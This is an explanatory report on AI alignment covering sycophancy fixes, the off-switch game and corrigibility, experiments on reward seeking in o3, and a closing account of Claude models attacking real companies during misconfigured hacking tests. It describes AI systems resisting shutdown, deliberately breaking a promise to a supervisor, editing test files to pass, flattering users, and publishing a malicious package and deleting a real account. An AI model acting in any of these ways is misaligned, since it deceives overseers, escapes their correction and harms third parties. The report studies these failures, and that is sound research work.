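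The answer is weaker when applied to training, because that is where a model gets its dispositions. If a developer rewards flattery for long enough, a model that began with good dispositions will probably lose them. The doctor can ignore a bad review, but a model ordinarily can't choose which rewards change its weights. Someone else has to keep the rewards from favoring flattery, and OpenAI's combination of reward signals had stopped doing so.

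OpenAI's accounts also do not establish that GPT-4o was aiming at good ratings, which would be reward seeking. A simple habit of agreeing would have produced the same behaviour. It is debatable whether the update was a failure of intent alignment. A model that gives the baker the encouragement she asks for is in one sense trying to do what she wants. Whether it is misaligned depends on whether "what she wants" means the encouragement or a business that survives. This is the conflict between present and future selves that Kirk and colleagues describe.

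### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and using the score as a reward signal. On a test with fixed messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. A model trained against a score like this may still learn forms of flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

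Anthropic also relied mainly on training. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people wanted personal advice, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not. Anthropic created synthetic conversations based on how people had pushed back, and trained new models on them. Another copy of Claude, rather than users, graded the answers against the company's written principles.

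In a difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to continue real conversations that older models had handled sycophantically. When the subject was relationships, it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of this came from the new training data, because other things also changed between the two models. The fix was a change to the model, but Anthropic knew what to train for only because it had studied conversations with real users.

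Training against flattery can also go too far. Anthropic tested whether its 4.5 models would change course when given older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10 per cent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. Claude Sonnet 5 was later much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic noted that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising.

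Nearly all these figures come from automated graders, and the two companies' numbers cannot be compared. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites findings that sycophancy scores change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers seldom check automated graders against people's perception of flattery. The improvement is also uneven. With its default prompt, GPT-5.4-mini still agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one of Naveed and Fain's tests.

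Other remedies change the product. OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities, and Anthropic added a banner that points people to human help when a separate program detects signs of suicidal thoughts. The banner may protect a vulnerable person, but it does not make the model's answers less sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's accuracy prompt made answers more reliable, but users liked them less, so a company that looks only at its ratings might well remove the prompt.

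Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's stored profile when a question calls for correction. By their figures, this would make a large difference to a product built on GPT-4o Mini and almost none to one built on Claude 4.6 Opus, which the profile hardly affects.

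## The off-switch game, a formal model of when a machine lets a person stop it

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because GPT-4o did nothing to keep itself in service. A machine that plans ahead might have a reason to resist, since it can achieve very little once switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An off switch is about the simplest safeguard for a model, but it protects people only if the model doesn't disable it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a rational machine would leave the switch working. The answer depends on how sure the machine is of what the person wants and how well the person decides, so it involves both the model and its context.

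### The game

An AI assistant is considering one action, such as booking an expensive hotel for its user. Let U be the value of the booking to her, positive if it would benefit her and negative if it would harm her. She can tell which it is, but the assistant has only probabilities. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch and making the booking. This is worth U, or E[U] on average.
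- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the booking and wait. If she lets it go ahead the result is worth U, and if she presses the switch the result is worth 0.

The assistant's only aim is to make the result as good for her as possible. It "prefers" an option only in the sense that the option has the highest expected value, which is the average value of all its possible results, weighted by their probability. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The game therefore models incentives and does not describe how any existing chatbot works.

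Suppose first that the user never makes a mistake. She allows the booking when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The proof that waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives is short:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
2. What holds in every case also holds on average. So E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off.
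3. If U might be negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because it replaces a possible loss with 0. If U might be positive, waiting is strictly better than switching off. An assistant that considers both possible will therefore strictly prefer to wait.
4. If the assistant is certain that U has some value u, waiting is worth max(u, 0), which is exactly what it can get by choosing the better of the other two options itself. The advantage of waiting is zero.

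In Russell's version of the hotel example, which Neth retells, the advantage of asking shrinks when the range of U shifts upward. If the assistant thinks every value of U between −40 and 60 is equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that the user agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still prefers to ask, but only slightly.

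The result closely resembles a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967, that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing. The user's decision is useful to the assistant because it reveals whether U is positive. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

Good's theorem holds only under conditions that Neth doubts real machines would meet. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information, because the information might be misleading. A machine that suspects it may draw the wrong conclusion from what it learns can also rationally refuse. That suspicion would be reasonable, since updating beliefs exactly as probability theory requires takes too much computation for large problems.

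### A user who makes mistakes

Suppose now that the booking is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the user makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the booking is good or bad. If the assistant waits, she allows a good booking with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. In all other cases she presses the switch and the result is worth 0. So

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

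acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Waiting is better than acting by 10(1 − p − e), which is positive exactly when e is below 1 − p. There is a simple way to see why. If the assistant acts without asking, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and if it asks, the user makes one with probability e. Since both kinds of mistake cost the same, the assistant leaves the decision to whichever of them is less likely to be wrong. (When p is below 0.5, switching off is better than acting, and the assistant waits if e is below p.)

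The table shows what each option is worth.

| Assistant's confidence (p) | Act without asking | Wait, user errs 0.5% | Wait, user errs 5% | Wait, user errs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.95 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.95 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.85 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

An assistant with confidence p = 0.6 waits for anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time. At p = 0.99, it bypasses anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. If the user errs 5 per cent of the time, the switch works for an assistant with p = 0.9 but provides no protection against one with p = 0.99. The more confident assistant would wait for a more careful person who errs only 0.5 per cent of the time.

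The answer to both counterfactual questions is therefore yes, and the two factors interact. Reducing the user's error rate from 20 to 5 per cent makes the assistant with a confidence of 0.9 wait, but it does not change what the other two do, because one was already waiting and the other still does not wait.

The same arithmetic applies if the user decides correctly but the assistant misunderstands her. Neth illustrates this with a noisy channel that sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no". In the second hotel example, where asking was better by only half a point, a misunderstanding rate above about 1.2 per cent makes the assistant book without asking. A clearer confirmation screen might lead the assistant to defer to her again without any change to the model.

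Bypassing the user can benefit her. If the assistant's confidence of 0.99 is accurate, a user who errs 5 per cent of the time gains 0.4 points on average by not being asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But bypassing the user can harm her if the assistant is overconfident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that each booking is good, when only 60 per cent are. It will act without asking, which is worth 2 points to her on average, whereas waiting for her would be worth 5.5.

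Designers cannot solve this by making the machine uncertain about everything, because a machine with no information about what people want is of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, machines were most valuable when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened their incentive to wait but made them less useful, especially when they had many possible actions.

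A fixed error rate is also a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and give the probability that the user allows the action as

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less rational user. On this formula, somebody who errs 5 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 43 per cent of the time when they are 1, and 0.3 per cent when they are 20. An assistant with a confidence of 0.99 would then ignore her about small things and wait for her about large ones, which sounds sensible. But important decisions are often complicated too. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that people will make more mistakes as machines propose longer and more complex plans, and that machines will have more reason to disregard them as a result.

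### What the machine has to want

So far, the assistant's only aim is to benefit the user. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result depends on a machine already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. In Christiano's terms, the game assumes intent alignment, and even that is sometimes not enough to keep the off switch working.

The result changes if the assistant has another aim. Suppose it cares only about a commission, worth 10 to it, that it earns on every booking. If the user would let it go ahead with probability q, waiting is worth 10q to the assistant and acting is worth 10, so it will bypass any user who might refuse. Its uncertainty about her wishes makes no difference, because her wishes do not affect its commission.

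Better human judgment does not help here either, although it restored deference in the earlier example. If most of the bookings are bad for the user, a more accurate user refuses more of them, so q falls and the assistant gains even more by bypassing her. Other changes to the surroundings might still work, such as a switch the assistant cannot reach, though a capable model may defeat such barriers. The game therefore supports part of the strong model-centric reply: better human judgment cannot give a machine with the wrong aim a reason to defer.

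In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty would not be enough. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair its safety measures or at least report when they break. Finally, it must preserve its makers' ability to correct it, even when it builds other systems.

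In the paper's example, programmers tell a machine to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. They assume they can express dissatisfaction if anything goes wrong. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it will try to find out. But it will resist if the programmers try to switch it off to stop it drugging people. To accept being switched off, it would need to be uncertain about the aim itself, not only about how to achieve it.

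### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

Another approach is to build acceptance of shutdown into the machine's goals. Soares and colleagues study a machine that pursues its ordinary goal until somebody presses a button, after which it gets a reward for shutting down. The machine has a reason to prevent the button press if the reward is too small, and to cause it if the reward is too large, perhaps by doing something alarming.

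*Utility indifference*, an idea from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, sets the reward equal to what the machine would have expected to gain if nobody had pressed the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any reward to prevent or cause the press. But it won't give up any reward to keep the button working either. For example, if it writes software for a fleet of diggers, it won't accept even a trivial delay to make them stop when somebody presses the button.

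The machine also has a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 points for heads and none for tails on a coin flip, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The machine gets that same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button, so it would also get 10 after tails. By its own calculation, building the arm raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

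Later proposals try to avoid these problems without relying on uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine several separate goals in strict order of priority. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for a machine that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Thornley wants machines that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of their shutdown buttons, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause it, because it may be desirable for a machine to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

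All these proposals would change the machine's goals or preferences and leave the person and the switch as they are.

### A sign error

A machine can also have the right general aim but be wrong about what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example caused by a single programming mistake. A machine must choose between a safe action, worth 1 to its user, and a risky one, worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half. Each user knows which group she is in and tells the machine what to do.

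In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of 2 for the first group and 54 for the second, so it rates that action best for everyone. When a user in the second group asks for the safe action, the machine's model can explain her request only as a rare mistake, and the machine takes the risky action anyway.

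This happens in 5 per cent of cases, and users lose 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other cases add at most 1.45 to the average, so users would on average be better off without the machine. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine ignores it for the same reason.

Carey then makes the machine obey shutdown commands automatically, whatever it believes. Users can always ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts to do anything else. This is worth 1 with the nine good machines and 0 with the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. A simple version of utility indifference compensates the machine for shutting down, but this works only if avoiding the switch leaves the machine worse off. If the machine gains even slightly by avoiding the switch,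 perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else, the protection fails again.

The proof that waiting is best does not cover this machine, because it holds only if the machine's beliefs about the person's wishes are sound. A machine that is certain of something false cannot correct that belief when someone presses the switch. Carey argues that this defeats the purpose of an off switch, which is to work when everything else has failed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named errors in the machine's model of the person as a subject for future work.

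Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that overrides the rest of the machine and has code simple enough to check rigorously. In this report's terms, the module would be part of the scaffold. But Carey also places a requirement on the model, which is that the machine have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and preferably a small incentive to keep it, even if much of the machine's programming is wrong. Carey thinks both are achievable, but does not show how.

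### Alignment between two players

The off-switch game is a special case of a more general model that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a few months earlier. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. It usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible will never show an observer where the spare filters are.

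In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences at the start. The solution is the pair of policies, or rules for how each player acts, with the highest expected reward. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed these behaviors.

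Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, which initially assigns equal probability to every preference, infers that she probably much prefers staples. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92.

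If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The robot is the same in both cases and always tries to do what she wants. It does better in the second because her action taught it more about her preferences.

The off-switch game makes precise the idea that alignment is a property of more than the AI model. The robot's policy can't be scored on its own, because its value depends on the person the robot works with. But the rules of the game commit the robot to the person's reward, so its intent is fixed before the game starts and only the outcome depends on the pair. Because the game assumes that the players' intentions already agree, it cannot show that intent alignment is also a property of the pair.

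The best pair of policies also requires the players to coordinate perfectly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute solutions and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In their larger problems, too, the person teaches through their actions and the robot interprets those actions as teaching. Without such teaching, a robot can learn only a limited amount by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if everything a person might sensibly do for one goal would also be sensible for another, a single action cannot make the robot certain of the first goal, however rational the person is.

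### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an assistant with perfect intentions may bypass a perfectly rational user. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, written for either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

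| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1 point. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any question concerns modern code, and she refuses only on version 1.0, where modern code would crash her computer. This raises the average payoff to 1.75 points.

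Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may ask a better-informed user fewer questions. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she knows the full number, it is best for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. She can then infer that any question concerns the other kind, and knowing the full number lets her make good use of this.

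If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, she can make every decision without any loss. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can, in specially constructed cases, turn an assistant that always asks her into one that almost never does.

Garber and colleagues also prove that when one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions without any loss. An assistant that knew everything its user knew would never need to wait for her. Greater knowledge could therefore remove more capable models' reason to ask, even if their intentions were perfect, which is a problem for anyone relying on their deference. Bypassing the user in these examples is good for her by the game's measure, but it becomes a concern when that measure leaves out something she cares about, such as having the final say. Garber and colleagues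 leave open whether their more surprising examples are common in practice.

### Playing more than once

These versions of the game all last one round, so a machine that accepts shutdown gives up no future benefit. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. In the first round, the machine proposes the bad action and the user tells it to shut down. The machine now knows that this action is bad, but it could still learn that the other is good and repeat it for most of the remaining rounds. If it cares only about the user's benefit, its best policy is to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the other action in the next round.

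Letting the user reply "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem, because she can then reject one action and keep the machine running for the next. If she still chooses to shut it down, the machine can infer that none of its possible actions would serve her better than shutting down, so it no longer has a reason to stay on.

Asking also takes up the user's time, which the original game leaves out. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be obedient but nearly useless. When the game accounts for that time, the best policy is to ask only when the answer is likely to matter, so the robot will sometimes act without giving anyone a chance to stop it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests that this may be acceptable if the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning it is right about as often as it expects to be. In the paper's examples, even machines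 that fail the strict test of corrigibility tend to pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the action the user has just rejected.

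## Training experiments on whose wishes a model serves

The rules of the off-switch game specify the machine's aim, but developers don't write an aim into a language model this way. They reward some answers more than others, and the model comes out of training with whatever dispositions this produces. Finding out whether a model has goals of its own therefore takes experiments. One of the most careful attempts concerns *reward seeking*, which means acting to please whatever grades the model, rather than its users or developers.

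During training, the grader is usually a program that scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. If it rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves the developers. Occasionally an accident makes the two behave differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a training version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number but also received a stray block of data indicating that a "grader" rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But one transcript can't show how often a model does this, or whether further training makes it more likely.

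### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), measures reward seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, needed a way to change those beliefs, but stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because capable models suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 saw that the grader and the users wanted different coding styles, it took this for a test and used the style the users wanted.

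They therefore trained the beliefs into the model's weights. For each preference, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, from an imaginary world in which somebody held that preference, and trained the model further on them. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preference, because the model might then have copied the AI's behavior.

Most of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as whether Python code should use single or double quotation marks, but teaching them one at a time still gave misleading results. The researchers trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style, so it appeared to be obeying the EU when it was still trying to please the leadership.

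The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of single quotes in the first copy) − (rate of single quotes in the second)

If a model uses single quotes 70 per cent of the time in the first copy and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap. A model that just defaults to single quotes uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero.

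Højmark and colleagues tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version served. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader. The gap between the grader and users had at least moved towards users, so a change in the gap seems more trustworthy than its absolute size.

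### What changed as o3 trained

The main experiment measured such a change in o3, using versions that OpenAI had saved at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early stage to the late one, while gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

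They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise, based on about 300 runs for each figure.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
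|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalls that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It works out that the grader's tests will fail if it keeps its word, and decides to make the promise and break it, calling this "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor". A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar difference between the versions.

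The late version kept its promise more often than the early version did when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply less honest. A developer who compared the two only under that condition would have concluded that the extra training had improved the model.

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to changing only the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three models from different developers, which differed in many ways. The two versions here are the same network at different points in one training run, and they received the same documents, tasks and tools. The 62-point difference between their gaps must therefore come from something that training changed in the weights. This strongly supports the weak form of the model-centric reply.

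It is less certain whether that something was reward seeking. The late version might have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so remembered more of them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the results. The flat gaps between users, leadership and EU law are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that favors neither of two authorities will show no gap however well it remembers their preferences.

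The rise was also uneven, clear on short programming problems and in the promise test but mixed on two other sets of tasks. All of it came from a single training run. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward seeking. The documents may also not have worked properly on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own recipe extensively and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Either way, it would be premature to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

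### The surroundings a model trains in

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had independently trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. This is called *reward hacking*, and it need not involve reward seeking, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests without representing a grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested these models on a choice between two ways of building lists in Python. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so rewarding one kind of cheating seems to have made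 the models more likely to do whatever they believed a grader would reward.

Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking can affect more than coding style, increasing misbehaviour on tasks unlike those in training. A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The rewards stay the same, but cheating no longer conflicts with the developers' instructions. The model therefore gets less practice at going against their wishes, though it can still learn other unwanted behaviour.

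This complicates the claim that goals belong to the model. A sentence in a training prompt is part of the surroundings, yet it can change what the weights learn, and the weights then go into every product built on them. In the report's notation, the surroundings act twice:

M = g(M₀, S₀, C₀), and then B = f(M, S, C)

Here M₀ is the model before this training, S₀ and C₀ are its surroundings during training, and g is the training process. The user ratings that OpenAI used as a reward were also part of these surroundings.

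How much this matters to someone depends on whether they can change S₀. The developer can, by fixing a faulty test or rewarding something else. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, rewarded qualities such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations from health, science and education, to study whether the good behaviour would carry over to situations unlike those in training. The supermarket with the recipe assistant rents M as it is and can choose only S and some of C, so it has to treat the model's dispositions as fixed, as in the model-centric reply.

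### How training can spread a trait that nobody rewards

OpenAI did not set out to reward thinking about graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form it is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the weight that selection gives to each attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when attempts with the trait tend to get more weight. The trait can then spread even if the reward takes no account of it.

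Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at coding tasks and thinks about the grader in 20 of them. It passes the tests in 16 of those 20 attempts and in 40 of the other 80. Suppose also, as a simplification, that training makes the next round resemble the 56 successful attempts. The covariance between thinking about the grader and passing is 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.56, or 0.048. Dividing this by the pass rate of 0.56 gives a rise of 8.6 percentage points, so the model now thinks about the grader in 28.6 per cent of attempts (16 out of 56), even though the tests checked only the code. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 72 per cent after five rounds in total. A trait with the same advantage that started at 1 per cent would reach only about 10 per cent.

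Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes using two quantities to predict a behaviour's course: how common it is before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. Using both worked better than using the starting frequency alone, because some behaviours became much more or less common during training.

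Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. If developers could identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait, they could remove it instead of training against each symptom. In the example above, they might find that thinking about the grader increases reward only because the tests can be fooled, and then write better tests.

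Better tests may not prevent reward seeking if a model trains on many kinds of task. Working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, unlike a trick that works for only one kind. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model, in which reward seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. This is still a hypothesis about real models, but it would be a problem for developers, because adding variety is also the standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson.

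### A goal, or habits tied to settings?

All this could in principle happen to a model with no goals. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can switch on. One example is a pattern that makes a robot grab rubbish whenever it sees some. The robot would leave a room cleaner, but it would not open a cupboard to look for more rubbish, whereas a robot with the goal of a clean room might.

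Redwood's models changed their coding style after learning what a grader preferred. The simplest kind of habit, such as editing test files when stuck, would not explain this change. The models applied a new belief about the grader to tasks where nobody had rewarded them for acting on it, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

There is also some evidence that models look for information about how they are graded. In tests designed to provoke reward seeking, versions of o3 opened the grading script or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found internal activity that represented the grader. Suppressing this activity changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

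A broader habit could still explain these findings, since the model may have learned to do whatever would score well, but only when its task looks like a graded exercise. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward seeking as a property of a model in a specified range of situations. Their example is a model that tries to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reasons about graders when it works as an agent on tasks that resemble its training.

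The same model could then look aligned in one setting and misaligned in another. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues from his own use of recent models that the part that talks to users, and apologises when it has failed to obey, does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who worked for good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. If he is right, chatting with a coding agent is a poor way to judge it. His evidence is informal, but it would be a mistake to assume that good behaviour in chat carries over to other work.

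If goals vary with the setting in this way, it may be wrong to say that a model has a single goal. Which goal appears in which setting still depends partly on the weights, however. The early and late versions of o3 faced the same tasks with the same instilled beliefs but differed in how far they followed the grader.

Researchers could distinguish a general goal from a broad habit by testing the same pairs of copies in situations less like their training, such as ordinary conversation or a project lasting several weeks. If the model has a general goal, the grader gap should persist there and the model should be willing to give up something else to win the grader's approval, whereas if it has a habit, the gap should shrink as the work becomes less like a graded exercise. The published tests mostly used short programming tasks, where the two explanations predict much the same behaviour. The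 mixed results on some tasks may reflect habits, but they may also reflect poorer recall, since the models remembered the documents less reliably in some settings.

It is also unclear why a model would serve its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to keep its developers from modifying it, and so protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these motives. A model with the second motive would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect anything it cared about.

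The answer matters for the strong form of the model-centric reply, the claim that no surroundings can override a capable model with bad aims. The late version of o3 was easy to influence. It broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it held one belief about the grader and 9 per cent when it held the other. People who control the grading therefore have a powerful means of directing the model, if they can convince it that they are in control. But they may grade badly, or the model may conclude that nobody is grading.

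Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might come to pursue reward on the current task or one of several similar things, some of which are at least as plausible. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models with such aims are easier to defend against than models that scheme for long-term power. Separate copies generally do not share a goal, since each cares only about the reward for its own actions, and many would settle for something their developers could easily provide. Redwood nevertheless expects wildly superhuman models of this kind to pose an enormous risk of loss of control, and concludes that developers will eventually have to learn how to avoid training them.

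## Claude models that attacked real companies during a misconfigured test

o3's broken promises hurt nobody, because the supervisor existed only in the test. In 2026, four Claude models attacked real organisations during exercises that Anthropic had told the models were simulations. At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the setup of the exercises. Six weeks later, after experiments on the models involved, it concluded that the models were also at fault.

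### What happened

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises described here. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but did not say which systems they were allowed to attack. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, as is usual when testing a model's full ability.

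Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth among runs it had missed in its first search.

- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all scanners that security companies use to inspect new packages. One of them leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used these to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
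- *Claude Opus 4.7* could not find its flag and looked for anything else belonging to the fictional target. It found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. In one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
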